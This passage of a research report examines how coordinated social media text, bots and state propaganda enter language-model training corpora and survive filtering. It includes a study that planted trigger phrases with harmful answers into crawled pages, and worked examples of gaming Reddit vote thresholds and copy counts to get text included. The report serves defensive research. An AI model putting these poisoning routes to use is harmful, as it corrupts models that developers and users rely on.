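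They concluded that they had "yet to see a single credible example of a malicious social bot". Their samples are strong evidence against the two estimates but weak evidence for that broader claim. Finding no bots in 109 accounts is statistically compatible with up to about 3% of the flagged followers being bots, which would be more than 7,000 accounts. They also did not check the accounts that Botometer had classified as human. Of the 132 vaccine accounts they originally sampled, 11 no longer existed. Platforms delete malicious accounts more often than legitimate ones, so the missing accounts may well have differed from those they checked.

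Botometer's developers replied that some of the German politicians in Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's data might use automation. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked all 27 politicians above the threshold and found one who did, by linking her Facebook page to Twitter. Most of the others had been inactive. The developers also released a fourth version, which has a separate classifier for each kind of bot and one for humans, and uses the result of the most confident classifier. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser accepted that it performed better overall, but thought the problems with other languages and with changes over time remained.

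The developers mainly respond that people misuse the scores. Yang and colleagues advise against using an arbitrary threshold. They suggest comparing the distribution of scores in two groups of accounts, or labelling some accounts from the population being studied and training a new classifier on them. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser also distrust comparing distributions, because the curves differed between groups that had the same share of bots. Many users ignored the developers' advice. For example, *Public Opinion Manipulation on Social Media*, a study of tweets about COVID-19, cites an AUC of 0.99 for version 4 and then splits accounts at a threshold, noting that 0.5 is the most common choice.

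### Estimates of how many bots there are

In the best-known estimate, Varol and colleagues estimated in 2017 that 9–15% of active Twitter accounts were bots. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser list two other prominent estimates that also rely on Botometer, one from Bessi and Ferrara and one from Pew Research Center. Elon Musk's team also used the tool during his dispute with Twitter in 2022.

| Estimate | What it counts | Share | What it can support |
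|---|---|---:|---|
| Varol and colleagues | Active Twitter accounts, 2017 | 9–15% | A rough guess, without a hand check of the flagged accounts |
| Bessi and Ferrara | Tweets during the 2016 US election | 19% | A claim about posts that look automated, with an unknown error |
| Pew Research Center | Tweets that link to popular websites | about 67% | A claim about automated link-sharing, which includes honest news feeds |
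| Keller and Klinger | Followers of German parties, 2017 | 9.9% | Very little, since a repeat gave 51.8% |
| Dunn and colleagues | Accounts that tweeted about vaccines | 3.8% | About 0.2% after hand checks, plus whatever the detector missed |
| Musk's team | "Visible" Twitter accounts | 33% | Nothing, because the threshold is unknown |

Botometer's maintainer, Kai-Cheng Yang, told the BBC that Musk's figure "doesn't mean anything", according to Techdirt's *Creator Of Botometer Goes On Media Tour*. Without a stated threshold for counting an account as a bot, nearly any percentage is possible. Twitter's own figure of under 5% covered only users it could show advertisements to, and outsiders could not check it.

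The estimates are also less independent than they look. Varol and colleagues used an early version of Botometer to get their range, and Botometer's developers then built the top of that range, 15%, into the tool's probability score. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser used the same 15% in their simulation. If the original figure was too high, so were Botometer's later probabilities.

None of these numbers measures deception, because they include honest bots and leave out paid humans. On Reddit, for example, the bots that outsiders know about are mostly helpful. In *Mapping the Reddit Bot Ecosystem*, Sun, Gaskin and colleagues (2026) studied 3,389 accounts that users had identified by replying "good bot" or "bad bot" at least ten times. They acknowledge that covert bots may delete their accounts before they collect ten votes. Reddit's official moderation bot alone has posted more than 600 million comments.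 A count of automated text on Reddit would consist largely of such messages and would be a poor measure of propaganda.

### Tests since the platforms closed their data

Nearly all this evidence describes Twitter before 2023. That year the company, now called X, ended free access to the interface researchers had used to collect accounts. Yang and colleagues report that many projects stopped as a result. A European law, the Digital Services Act, requires large platforms to give researchers data, but Yang and colleagues were unsure how much it would help. Two tests from 2026 worked around the loss of access, one by using an artificial platform and the other by using accounts from 2017 and 2018.

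*Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026) describes a five-day experiment on a small artificial social network with 80 bots and 225 recruits, only 86 of whom took an active part. The bots promoted four messages, such as support for a wealth tax. The program controlling them had learned by trial and error, gaining points for influence and losing points when a detector suspended one of its accounts. It could change whom a bot followed, how often the bot posted and how positive its posts were.

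Detectors trained on the older Twitter datasets classified between 39% and 56% of accounts correctly, while labelling every account a bot would have scored 51%. One of these detectors, RFS, was also used to detect bots on the platform, so the bots had a direct incentive to evade it. But another, BotBuster, did little better, at 43% to 56%. Four older open-weight language models, given examples and asked to identify the bots, scored 48% to 53%.

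Retraining on accounts from the experiment raised the best language model's F1 score from 0.48 to 0.75. F1 combines the share of bots found with the share of flagged accounts that are bots. Flagging every account would have scored 0.68, so 0.75 is a modest result. A platform facing a new campaign would also have no labelled examples of it to retrain on. The participants' pooled reports were right about 65% of accounts, but 38 of the 80 bots went unreported.

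This experiment tested bots that adapt their behaviour. Bots that write with language models are a different problem, and there is less evidence about them. *TRACE-Bot* (2026), which proposes a new detector, argues that existing detectors lose accuracy on these bots because they rely too heavily on linguistic patterns. This is plausible, since campaigns no longer need the templates that made their wording easy to spot. But Katyal (2026), in *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection*, knew of no public, hand-labelled dataset of accounts confirmed to be bots that write with language models. Without a good dataset, outsiders can't tell how much accuracy existing detectors lose.

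### When only the text is left

A company that trains a language model has a further handicap because it gets mostly text. Katyal's experiment gives some idea of how much this hurts detection. Using 2,432 Twitter accounts, he trained one classifier on 24 account features, such as age and follower counts, and another on 12 text features from the profile description and a single tweet. The account classifier had an AUC of 0.977 and the text classifier 0.830.

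Both figures are probably too high for the reasons Hays and colleagues gave, since Katyal trained and tested on one old dataset in which 46% of the humans and 1% of the bots were verified. The gap between them is still informative. At the default threshold, the text classifier flagged 13% of humans and missed 32% of bots. On a forum where 5% of accounts are bots, about 22% of the accounts it flagged would be bots, and a developer who deleted all the flagged accounts would remove more than three humans for every bot. With the account classifier's error rates, about 58% of the flagged accounts would be bots.

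Katyal then edited the bots' tweets so that they had as many links, hashtags and mentions as human tweets. This lowered the text classifier's AUC on that test set from 0.842 to 0.785. When he instead directly replaced the feature values with values typical of humans, the AUC fell to 0.466, below chance. The account classifier's AUC didn't change, because none of its features depends on the tweets. Katyal did not use a language model to rewrite the tweets, and his text features were crude counts, such as the number of words or exclamation marks. A classifier that reads whole posts could pick up signs of a bot that these counts miss, though a campaign could hide some of those signs by rewriting its posts entirely.

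Filters that judge documents in a training corpus often have even less information than Katyal's text classifier had. A page may still include a username or a date, but it usually lacks the account's creation date, followers and other posts, as well as the exact posting times that coordination detectors need.

The developer can still search the whole corpus for copies of the same paragraph. But thousands of copies could come from a propaganda campaign, a news agency story or a joke that many people liked.

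## How social media text gets into training sets

How much a developer can learn about the people behind a text depends on how the text reached the corpus. A bulk archive of Reddit records the username and exact time of every comment, while a web crawler gets only what the page displays. Reddit is the best-documented source because the developers of several models and open corpora have published what they took from it. Much less is public about X and Facebook, whose owners train models themselves.

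### Archives of Reddit posts

Pushshift, a project that began collecting Reddit data in 2015, copied new posts in close to real time and also collected older ones back to the site's beginning. By April 2019 it held about 652 million submissions (the posts that open a thread) and 5.6 billion comments, according to *The Pushshift Reddit Dataset* (2020). *Super-Linear Growth and Rising Inequality in Online Social Communities* (2025) describes the record for each comment, which includes the author's username, the time of posting, the votes it received and the author's karma, a running score based on other users' votes. Anyone with the archive can look up an account's other comments and check which accounts posted at the same time, which is most of the information needed to detect coordination.

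Model developers have used little of this information. Meta trained two early models partly on Pushshift data: the chatbot described in *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020) and the language model in *OPT* (2022). The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit that publishes its training data, used the Pushshift archive for the corpus in *Dolma* (2024). It included rewritten Reddit threads in the training data for a later model, described in *Olmo 3* (2025). Reddit's topic communities are called subreddits. The table shows what each project took from Reddit.

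| Model or corpus | Reddit text | Selection |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's 2020 chatbot | 1.5 billion comments, up to July 2019 | Dropped comments by known bots and all replies below them |
| OPT | Part of the Pushshift archive | Kept only the longest chain of comments in each thread |
| Dolma | 378 million posts, December 2005 to March 2023 | Kept long posts, and only comments with a score of at least 3 |
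| Olmo 3 | 5.9 billion tokens of quiz questions | Used threads from academically relevant subreddits |

Only the 2020 chatbot's developers tried to remove bots. The bots that Reddit users recognise are mostly helpful, so a list of known bots would remove many moderation notices but miss a covert campaign. Because OPT's rule selects the longest chain in each thread, it might even favour a campaign that stages long conversations between its own accounts.

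Dolma excludes comments under 500 characters, which would leave out most slogans and one-line replies. It also excludes posts that moderators had removed and everything from 26,123 banned or sexually explicit subreddits. This removes spam that moderators caught quickly, but Pushshift copied posts soon after they appeared, so its archive may still contain posts that moderators removed later.

Dolma's developers treated every post as a separate document because small test models did better that way than with whole threads. A model trained on Dolma therefore can't learn from it, for example, that the same five accounts always agree with one another.

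Reddit supplied about 80 billion of Dolma's three trillion tokens, or just under 3%. Adding Reddit data to a later mix brought no consistent improvement, according to *OLMoE* (2024), and Olmo 3's pretraining mix has no separate Reddit source. Quiz questions based on Reddit threads make up 5.9% of the tokens in Olmo 3's midtraining, a shorter stage on selected text that follows the main pretraining run. GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, wrote the questions from submissions to academic subreddits and the comments below them. This process discards the usernames and original wording, but it could turn a false claim into the correct answer to a quiz question. That is less likely for political claims because the subreddits are academic.

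Reddit cut off Pushshift's access in 2023, and the Coalition for Independent Technology Research objected in an open letter, *Restricting Reddit Data Access Threatens Online Safety & Public-Interest Research*. Copies of Reddit data still circulate, including an archive on the data-sharing site source.coop that covers June 2005 to December 2025 and has no stated licence. Other forums supply archives too. For example, the midtraining data in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) includes 1.26 billion tokens from a September 2024 copy of Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites.

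### Selecting pages by votes

Reddit votes have also determined which other websites models learn from. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, by Radford, Wu and colleagues, describes WebText, the corpus on which OpenAI trained GPT-2, its 2019 model. The researchers wanted better pages than Common Crawl offered but could not check millions of pages by hand, so they collected the pages linked from Reddit submissions with a score of at least 3. A score is roughly upvotes minus downvotes.

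*WebText Background*, from the documentation for OpenWebText2, a public imitation of WebText, calls this approach "decentralized curation". WebText covered submissions up to December 2017 and contained about 40 gigabytes of text. According to DFRLab, an expanded version made up 22% of GPT-3's training mix.

A few coordinated accounts could easily meet this threshold. A submission starts with a score of 1, because Reddit counts the author's own vote. Suppose a campaign adds $c$ upvotes from its other accounts, while ordinary users cast $u$ upvotes and $d$ downvotes. The page enters the corpus if

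$$1 + c + u - d \geq 3.$$

If a campaign has two extra accounts, $c = 2$ and every link that ordinary users ignore gets in. The same three accounts could do this for hundreds of links. The campaign could also use downvotes to keep pages out. Two more downvotes would push a link with a score of 4 below the threshold, though the same page might still qualify through another submission.

The rule treated a page with a score of 3 the same as one with a score of 30,000, so a campaign could add many pages with little effort but could not give any of them extra weight. Reddit forbids vote manipulation, so the accounts a campaign used risked suspension. OpenAI never released WebText, so outsiders can't check whether any campaign added pages this way. OpenWebText2 would be easier to investigate. Its *Dataset Replication* lists the information the dataset keeps with each page, including the IDs of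 the Reddit submissions that linked there. A researcher could match those IDs to an archive and find out who submitted the links.

Dolma's developers cited WebText as a precedent when they set the same threshold for comments. Newer corpora mostly rely on quality classifiers, but votes still indirectly influence some of these classifiers. The classifier in *DataComp-LM* (2024) learned to distinguish 200,000 examples of good text from 200,000 ordinary web documents. About half of the good examples came from r/ExplainLikeImFive, a subreddit where people ask for simple explanations. Each of these combined a question with its highest-scoring answer. *GneissWeb* (2025) describes another corpus that uses this classifier, and Olmo 3's developers trained their own version partly on answers from the same subreddit.

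Coordinated voting would have much less effect here than on WebText. A campaign would have to get its answers to the top of many threads, and a few hundred among 200,000 good examples would barely change the classifier. The classifier also responds more to style than to accuracy. In *Predictive Data Selection* (2025), the features that raise a page's score most include "Why", "Edit:" and "ELI5", the usual abbreviation of the subreddit's name.

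A campaign would probably do better to write web pages that resemble helpful Reddit answers than to seek Reddit votes, because such pages need no votes. A high score also matters more than it did in WebText, because Olmo 3's developers repeated the web pages with the highest quality scores up to seven times.

### Licences and lawsuits

Reddit now sells access to its posts. According to Columbia Journalism Review, it announced a licence in February 2024 that gives Google real-time content for $60 million a year, and later made a similar deal with OpenAI worth an estimated $70 million a year. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI's agreement allows it to train models on Reddit content.

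The price of a licence doesn't show how many Reddit posts end up in pretraining, because developers can also use the same feed for retrieval. Columbia Journalism Review cites an analysis that found Reddit was the site Google's AI Overviews cited most between August 2024 and June 2025, but those citations come from search. A licensed feed could include usernames and vote counts, which would help a developer find coordinated accounts. Whether Google or OpenAI uses them for this is not public.

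The market for these licences has become less certain. EMARKETER's *Reddit reportedly weighs ending Google content licensing deal* describes Reddit's worry that AI answers reduce visits to its site. In August 2026, Reddit's shares fell 21% after the company reported no new AI licences, according to The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026).

Reddit has also sued companies that it says took text without paying. It sued Anthropic in June 2025 for scraping posts to train Claude, and in October it sued the AI search company Perplexity and three data-scraping firms (Rumage, 2025, *Reddit Isn't Just Suing Perplexity*). Reddit alleges that Perplexity hired at least one middleman to collect billions of pages of Reddit material from Google's search results (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). If the allegation is true, an AI company can get a site's text in bulk without visiting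 the site. The parties were still arguing the case in April 2026 (Perlman, 2026, *Reddit Defends Data-Scraping Claims Against Perplexity*).

### Platforms that train on their own users' posts

X and Meta don't need a licence to train on posts from their own platforms. X's terms of service from November 2024 let it train AI models on users' posts. In June 2025 X barred outside developers from using its posts to train large models. Meta announced in April 2025 that it would train on public posts and comments by adults in the European Union, as it already did elsewhere. The company said it would also use people's conversations with its AI assistant, but not their private messages to friends and family.

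Social media companies that train their own models know far more about the accounts on their platforms than outside developers do, because they can see login records and devices and keep records of the networks they have removed. Meta could, for example, exclude every post by an account it has ever suspended for deception, but it has not said publicly whether it does. Suspending an account after a training run also doesn't change the model already trained. Meta lets European users object to the use of their posts for training. Operators of fake accounts have no reason to object, so if many real users did, fake accounts' share of the remaining text would rise slightly.

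### Forums and comment sections in web crawls

Common Crawl's crawler visits websites without logging in. Facebook and Instagram show most posts only to logged-in users, and X has restricted what logged-out visitors can see since 2023. A general crawl therefore probably collects little text from these platforms.

Sites can also ask crawlers to stay away through robots.txt, a file that lists the pages crawlers may visit. Crawlers can ignore it, as DFRLab points out, so some sites limit how many pages a visitor can load. Reddit now blocks AI companies that have not agreed to its terms. But a block applies only to future visits, and developers also use old crawls. Olmo 3's web data comes from 104 releases of Common Crawl, the last from the end of 2024.

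Smaller forums, blogs and article comment sections are much easier to collect. Graf and colleagues detected comments on 3.4% of the Common Crawl pages they sampled, but they estimate that only a small fraction of comments planted there would remain in a finished corpus.

Common Crawl supplies 4.5 trillion tokens, or 76%, of Olmo 3's pretraining mix, so even a small share of it can amount to a lot of text. If 2% of those tokens came from forums and comment sections, that would be 90 billion tokens, more than all the Reddit text in Dolma.

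### Copies and links on other sites

Campaign text can also enter a corpus through websites that have no connection to the campaign. In *The Russian Propaganda Nesting Doll*, Schafer, Benzoni and colleagues (2024) searched the web for copies of 1,547 articles that the Russian state broadcaster RT published in 2023. They found identical or nearly identical text on roughly 400 other domains. One was a site about sports, grilling and cars whose world news came almost entirely from RT.

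Some sites credited RT, but many did not. Reddit bans links to RT, but it was still among the 15 most common domains because users linked to copies on other sites. Schafer and colleagues could not determine the site owners' motives. Some may have shared RT's politics, while others may just have wanted free articles to run with advertisements.

A developer who blocks RT's own domain would miss all these copies. Deduplication can also hide the source. When Olmo 3's developers found a group of nearly identical pages, they kept the one Common Crawl had collected most recently, so the surviving copy of an RT article could be the one on the grilling site, with no mention of RT.

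A page that links to a campaign site without quoting it adds only its own words to a corpus. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) found that 3% of the pages it reviewed explained that the Pravda network was part of a Russia-aligned operation, while most treated its articles as credible. More than three-quarters of the pages were on commentary sites, and almost a fifth belonged to news outlets, fact-checkers, universities or nonprofits. ISD classified pages by how they treated their source, so a page that cited Pravda for an accurate quotation would also count as treating it as credible.

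Links can also bring more crawlers to a site. ISD notes that search engines treat a link as a sign of trust, even if the linking page disputes the article. DFRLab found that Common Crawl began collecting far more of the English Pravda site in November 2024, probably because its software had started to rate the domain as more valuable. Links from outside sites may have contributed, but DFRLab did not test this.

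Wikipedia matters more than its size suggests, because developers often add it to a corpus separately. In early 2025, DFRLab and CheckFirst found 1,907 links to Pravda sites on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. Russian-language pages had 922 of the links, Ukrainian-language pages 580 and English-language pages 133.

The number of links is a poor measure of how much propaganda is on Wikipedia. Most of the links pointed to the network's older sites, such as crimea-news.com, and VIGINUM found that the older local sites published a lot of harmless news. Many of the Ukrainian pages documented Russian military losses, which the Kremlin has little reason to promote.

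Few of these links would appear in a model's training data. Olmo 3's separate Wikipedia source dates from March 2023, three months before the first "pravda" sites launched, and its developers removed the pages' markup. If an editor based a sentence on an article from one of the older sites, the sentence could remain, but without the footnote citing the article.

News stories and fact-checks also bring campaign posts into corpora by quoting them. These articles often name the account and explain what is wrong with the post, so the training data contains the claim together with its rebuttal. Community Notes, the corrections that users write on X, can also pair a claim with its rebuttal. DFRLab examined 153 notes that cited Pravda sites and found that most did so to debunk a claim or point out the Russian connection.

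### What developers disclose

Anyone can download Dolma and search it for a campaign's text, but only the companies that train the leading commercial models can search those models' corpora. OpenAI published the rough proportions of GPT-3's sources, but companies have generally disclosed less about later models. Memorization tests offer some clues, although DFRLab cautions that they can't precisely reconstruct a model's training data.

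Since August 2025 the European Union's AI Act has required companies that release new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. A summary can show that a company used social media posts, but outsiders can't search it for a campaign's text or find out which accounts wrote the posts. Researchers therefore mostly study open corpora and assume that commercial ones are similar. This assumption is weakest for Google, Meta and X, which can train on large collections of posts that open corpora lack.

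## How much survives crawling and cleaning

Cleaning removes most of what crawlers collect. Olmo 3's developers started with 252.6 billion web documents and used about 3.2 billion of them, or a little over 1%, in pretraining. They designed the cleaning steps to remove junk and duplicates, so a campaign's text can pass them if it reads like ordinary English and is not an obvious copy.

### From a crawled page to a training document

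*FLUX* (2026) reports that pipelines for Common Crawl differ in detail but largely share a core design. The table follows the pipeline in *Olmo 3*, which Graf and colleagues also used for their tests.

| Step | What it is meant to remove | Documents left (billions) |
|---|---|---:|
| Fetching and text extraction | Menus, page code and other boilerplate | 252.6 |
| Rules and language filter | Spam and adult sites, very short or garbled pages, text not in English | 38.7 |
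| Exact deduplication | Identical documents | 12.8 |
| Near-duplicate removal | Documents that differ only in details such as headers | 9.8 |
| Repeated-passage removal | Boilerplate that recurs across pages | 9.7 |
| Quality classifier and sampling | Low-scoring pages and surplus pages on less useful topics | 3.2 |

Common Crawl saves a page's HTML, the code from which a browser builds the page, without running any scripts. An extraction program then tries to keep only the main text. It produces one block of plain text, in which an article can run straight into the comments below it. This can change what a page seems to be about. *No comments* (2021) compared the topics that software detected on a French-language vaccine-critical blog with and without its comment sections, and found major differences.

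Rule-based filters come next. A filter for banned words in web addresses, aimed at spam and adult sites, removed about 1% of documents. Limits on length removed 40%, a rule against pages with too many symbols or too few letters removed 22%, and a rule against repetition within a page removed another 13%. Rules of this kind go back to Gopher, an earlier language model from DeepMind, and have become standard, according to *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025). The repetition rule checks each page separately, so it would not remove 500 pages that each contain the same slogan once.

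A small classifier then keeps only documents it rates at least 65% likely to be in English. This excludes Pravda pages in the network's 46 other languages, but developers who want text in those languages use similar steps. *FineWeb2* (2025) describes a pipeline that sets separate thresholds for each language and has produced corpora in more than 1,000 languages. Graf and colleagues warn that a campaign could more easily saturate a language that has little text online.

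The quality classifier comes last. Besides the Reddit explanations, its examples of good text were mostly conversations with chatbots, some real and some machine-written. Olmo 3's developers discarded the lowest-scoring 40% of pages on each topic. Because the classifier responds mostly to style, a false claim can pass. In one of Graf and colleagues' simulations, a page containing a comment that claimed gravity does not exist in Australia passed every filter, with a quality score about 300 times the threshold.

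### Why no step looks for coordination

Developers usually choose filters by training small models on differently filtered data and comparing their scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning. Wettig, Lo and colleagues observe in *Organize the Web* (2025) that researchers commonly call data "higher quality" if it produces better test scores. Removing propaganda is unlikely to improve a model's answers to science questions, so this method gives developers little reason to add a filter for it.

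Most filters also score one document at a time, while coordination is a relation between documents or accounts. Deduplication compares documents, but only by their wording.

Any new step would also have to be very cheap. Olmo 3's developers spent about $11,300 on computing to run the rules and classifiers over their 252.6 billion documents, or about a dollar per 22 million. That is enough to count the symbols in each document, but not to investigate who runs the website it came from.

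### An estimate for comments

Graf and colleagues measured how often text in a comment section would survive crawling and cleaning. They scanned 181,857 pages from a late 2025 release of Common Crawl and detected comments on 3.4% of them. In saved copies of those pages, they replaced the comments with short questions and answers, averaging 37.5 words, and ran the pages through Olmo 3's cleaning steps. They posted nothing on live websites.

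| Condition | Share that meets it | Share of all scanned pages left |
|---|---:|---:|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Extraction keeps the inserted text | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| The page passes the rules | 28.8% | 0.70% |
| The page passes the English filters | 40.4% | 0.28% |
| The page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% | 0.13% |

The three filter stages together let through

$$0.288 \times 0.404 \times 0.471 \approx 0.055,$$

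or 5.5% of the pages on which the text survived extraction. The whole chain gives

$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013,$$

or about 0.13% of crawled pages. (Their introduction gives 0.15%, a difference too small to matter here.)

This figure is an upper limit on the share of crawled pages a campaign could affect through comments, because reaching it would require a comment on every page with a comment section. A campaign that reached one such page in a thousand would affect about 0.00013% of crawled pages.

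The results for original comments are more useful for understanding campaigns that are not aimed at models. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, not much more often than pages with the inserted text. If extraction keeps 71.9% of ordinary comments too, a comment on a crawled page has about a 5% chance of reaching the finished corpus, regardless of who wrote it or why.

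The two rates are similar because the filters score whole pages, so a comment's survival depends largely on the article above it. A 37-word comment can pass if it appears under a long blog post, but Dolma's developers, who treated each Reddit post as a separate document, would have dropped it for being too short.

### How firm the estimate is

Graf and colleagues compare their 0.13% figure for comments with Wikipedia's 0.067% share of the documents in Dolma 3. But Wikipedia's figure is a share of the documents that remain after cleaning, while the figure for comments is a share of all crawled pages, most of which never reach the corpus. About 15% of Olmo 3's crawled documents passed the rules and language filter, and 60% of those would pass the quality cutoff, which leaves 9%. Dividing 0.13% by 9% gives about 1.5% of cleaned documents, if deduplication removes pages with and without comments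 at the same rate.

Counting documents also overstates how much of the text is comments. A comment of 37.5 words is about 50 tokens, while the average web document in Olmo 3's cleaned pool has about 840. If each affected page held one such comment, the comments would make up about 0.09% of tokens, compared with 0.04% for Wikipedia. The upper bound for comments is therefore about twenty times Wikipedia's share of documents but only about twice its share of tokens.

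Many websites would not accept the comments. In an appendix, Graf and colleagues counted 372,883 pages with comment sections, of which only 84,429 (23%) allowed comments without an account. Counting only those pages would lower the estimate from 0.13% to 0.03%. Some sites also block spam on their servers, which a scan of saved pages can't detect. But these obstacles don't affect the 7.2% rate for ordinary comments, because those comments had already passed any checks the sites had.

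The sample sizes are hard to reconcile. The appendix lists 372,883 pages with comments from 100 crawl files, while the main analysis scanned only 181,857 pages in total from 200 files. The appendix scan therefore found about 3,700 pages with comments per file, compared with about 31 in the main analysis. The main analysis probably sampled a small part of each file, but the two scans may also have defined a comment page differently. Graf and colleagues don't give the total number of pages in the appendix scan, so readers can't use it to check the finding that 3.4% of pages had comments.

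Other evidence suggests that 3.4% may be too low for all online discussion. Wettig and colleagues classified the pages in a 200-billion-token corpus that had been filtered with rules and deduplicated, but not filtered with a quality classifier. Pages consisting mainly of comments or forum posts made up 8.3% of the text. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 8.3% leaves out articles with a few comments underneath and measures text instead of pages, which gives long forum threads more weight. But Graf and colleagues searched for signs of particular comment software, so they may have missed some forums.

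The result also depends on the pipeline. In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) ran three common extraction programs on the same pages and then applied identical filters. Of the pages that survived the filters with at least one program, only 39% survived with more than one. jusText focuses on full English sentences, while trafilatura tries to capture comments. The 71.9% figure applies to the third program, Resiliparse.

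The choice of quality classifier matters at least as much. Wettig and colleagues tested one that favours educational pages, and it cut the share of comments and forums from 8.3% to 4.4%. The DataComp-LM classifier, on which Olmo 3's developers modelled theirs, raised it to 12.4%. Obvious spam and advertising fell from 2.2% of the corpus to 0.5% with the first classifier and 1.4% with the second. According to *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)*, the developers of Nemotron-CC, another large corpus, stopped applying the standard rules to pages that classifiers already rated highly. Those rules were the strictest of the three filter stages in Graf and colleagues' test, so more comments might survive in such a corpus.

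The 0.13% is best read as a rough estimate for one open pipeline. Still, a pipeline would have to be very different to remove almost all comments.

### Why advertisements drop out

Graf and colleagues examined more than a million automated advertising slots on 330,567 crawled pages and found no text advertisements. About 93% of the slots were empty, because a script fills them only when someone opens the page in a browser.

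A crawler that runs scripts would not collect much more. Graf and colleagues loaded 10,000 of the pages in such a crawler, and most of the slots filled. But 76% of all slots held a frame from another website, and browsers keep the text in such frames separate from the page. Another 5.6% contained readable text, but this was Google's automatic topic links and stray bits of code, not text from advertisers.

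These results don't cover sponsored articles or other advertising that a site's owner publishes directly, because Graf and colleagues left them out. Such text is part of the page itself, so the paid press releases on the Glassbridge sites, for example, would go through the same filters as news stories.

### Copied articles and repeated comments

Deduplication works much better on copied articles than on copied comments. To find near-duplicates, Olmo 3's developers broke each document into short overlapping sequences of tokens. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of sequences in two documents, their similarity is

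$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|},$$

the number of sequences they share divided by the number that occur in either. The developers treated documents as duplicates at a similarity of about 0.80.

Suppose two websites publish the same 800-word article and each adds 50 words of its own. At roughly one sequence per word, the pages share 800 of 900 sequences. Their similarity is 0.89, so the pipeline removes one of them. Suppose instead that the same 38-word comment appears under two different 800-word articles. Those pages share 38 of 1,638 sequences, a similarity of 0.02, so the pipeline keeps both.

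Removing repeated passages doesn't help with short comments either, because that step applies only to passages of at least 500 bytes, which is more than 80 English words. Graf and colleagues added deduplication of whole documents to their test, and this didn't change how much survived. Their sample was tiny compared with a full crawl, so it probably contained few copied pages.

Even for articles, the number of copies that survive depends on how exact they are. Olmo 3's developers searched the entire collection for identical documents, which reduces a thousand exact copies to one. However, they searched for near-duplicates separately in 32 parts of the collection. If a thousand copies with different headers were spread at random over those parts, as many as 32 could remain, though about 97% would still be removed.

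### When copying adds weight

Some developers remove copies but then use the number of copies to decide how much weight the remaining one gets. *FineWeb2* cites an earlier scheme in which a document with two to five copies appears three times in the training data and one with more than 1,000 copies appears ten times. Under that scheme, mass copying would give a campaign article ten times the weight of an article that nobody had copied.

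FineWeb2's developers thought this gave too much weight to the most-copied text. In their French data, the rules removed an above-average share of both the documents with no copies and the 0.1% with the most copies. They therefore gave the highest weight, also up to ten repetitions, to documents with an intermediate number of copies. A propaganda story might therefore get more weight if a moderate number of sites republished it than if it appeared on thousands of spam pages.

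*Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025) reports that heavily copied text was likely to be of higher quality in the corpus it studied. A quality classifier had already filtered that corpus, so much of the worst mass-copied material was probably gone.

According to the *xGen-small Technical Report* (2025), many pipelines deliberately leave some near-duplicates in place so that widely copied documents count for more. *K2-V2* (2025) instead describes keeping one document from each group of near-duplicates across 99 crawls and then choosing which documents to repeat.

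Copy counts, like Reddit votes, can be manipulated when they are used as a sign of quality. If many independent editors republish an article, that is some evidence of its value, but one operator with a hundred websites can produce the same count. The count is noisy even without manipulation, because a page that stays online for ten years may appear in dozens of crawls though nobody copied it.

### Rewriting by a language model

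Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. To see how this affects planted text, Graf and colleagues inserted four kinds of text into pages that had passed every filter, then had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

| Inserted text | Documents | Share in which it survived |
|---|---:|---:|
| A claim that one company or product is better than a rival | 300 | 65.3% |
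| A trigger phrase attached to a harmful answer | 300 | 6.7% |
| Garbled characters after a trigger | 257 | 1.2% |
| A word-for-word repetition of the preceding text after a trigger | 310 | 1.0% |

Rewriting destroys planted text that depends on exact characters, because the model replaces strange strings with normal prose. It affects plain claims much less, because they keep their meaning when reworded. The harmful answers in the second row survived in 70% of documents even though their triggers mostly disappeared. Most coordinated content consists of plain claims without triggers, so much of it would probably survive rewriting.

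The 65.3% comes from one rewriting model and one instruction, and another language model judged whether these claims had survived. Graf and colleagues didn't measure whether the rewritten text still attributed the claim to a commenter. If it didn't, one person's opinion would read like a statement from an encyclopedia. Rewriting also makes campaign text harder to find, because a search for the original sentences would miss the reworded claims.

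## What has been found in training corpora

Most of the coordinated text that researchers have found in training corpora is state-coordinated media. Governments publish it in bulk through newspapers, apps and websites, so researchers can collect copies and search a corpus for the same wording. Researchers seldom have a comparable collection of bot posts, and they know much less about how many a corpus contains.

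### Chinese government scripts in CulturaX

Waight and colleagues searched the roughly 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX. CulturaX is an open corpus of cleaned and deduplicated Common Crawl text, with 6.3 trillion tokens in 167 languages.

The researchers compared these documents with two collections of state-coordinated media. One has 530,694 articles that Chinese party and commercial newspapers printed between 2012 and 2022, apparently on orders from the central government. The other has 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, the app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought.

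To compare two documents, Waight and colleagues counted the sequences of five consecutive words that they shared. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of sequences in the two documents, and no sequence repeats within a document, their measure is

$$\cos(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{\sqrt{|A|\,|B|}}.$$

Two documents counted as a match if they scored 0.2 or above. For example, a newspaper article with 400 sequences and a web page with 900 match if they share at least 120, because the square root of 400 × 900 is 600, and 120 is 0.2 of that. A single copied passage of 124 words contains 120 sequences.

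Two research assistants checked this threshold by reading pairs of documents and judging whether one had copied from the other or both had copied from a third text. Among pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3, one assistant saw copying in 85.6% and the other in 94.8%. Most of the weakest matches are therefore copies, though some may be coincidences.

Over 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of CulturaX, matched. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the rate was between 3.28% and 23.98%, depending on the keyword. Documents about soccer or the weather matched at about the overall rate.

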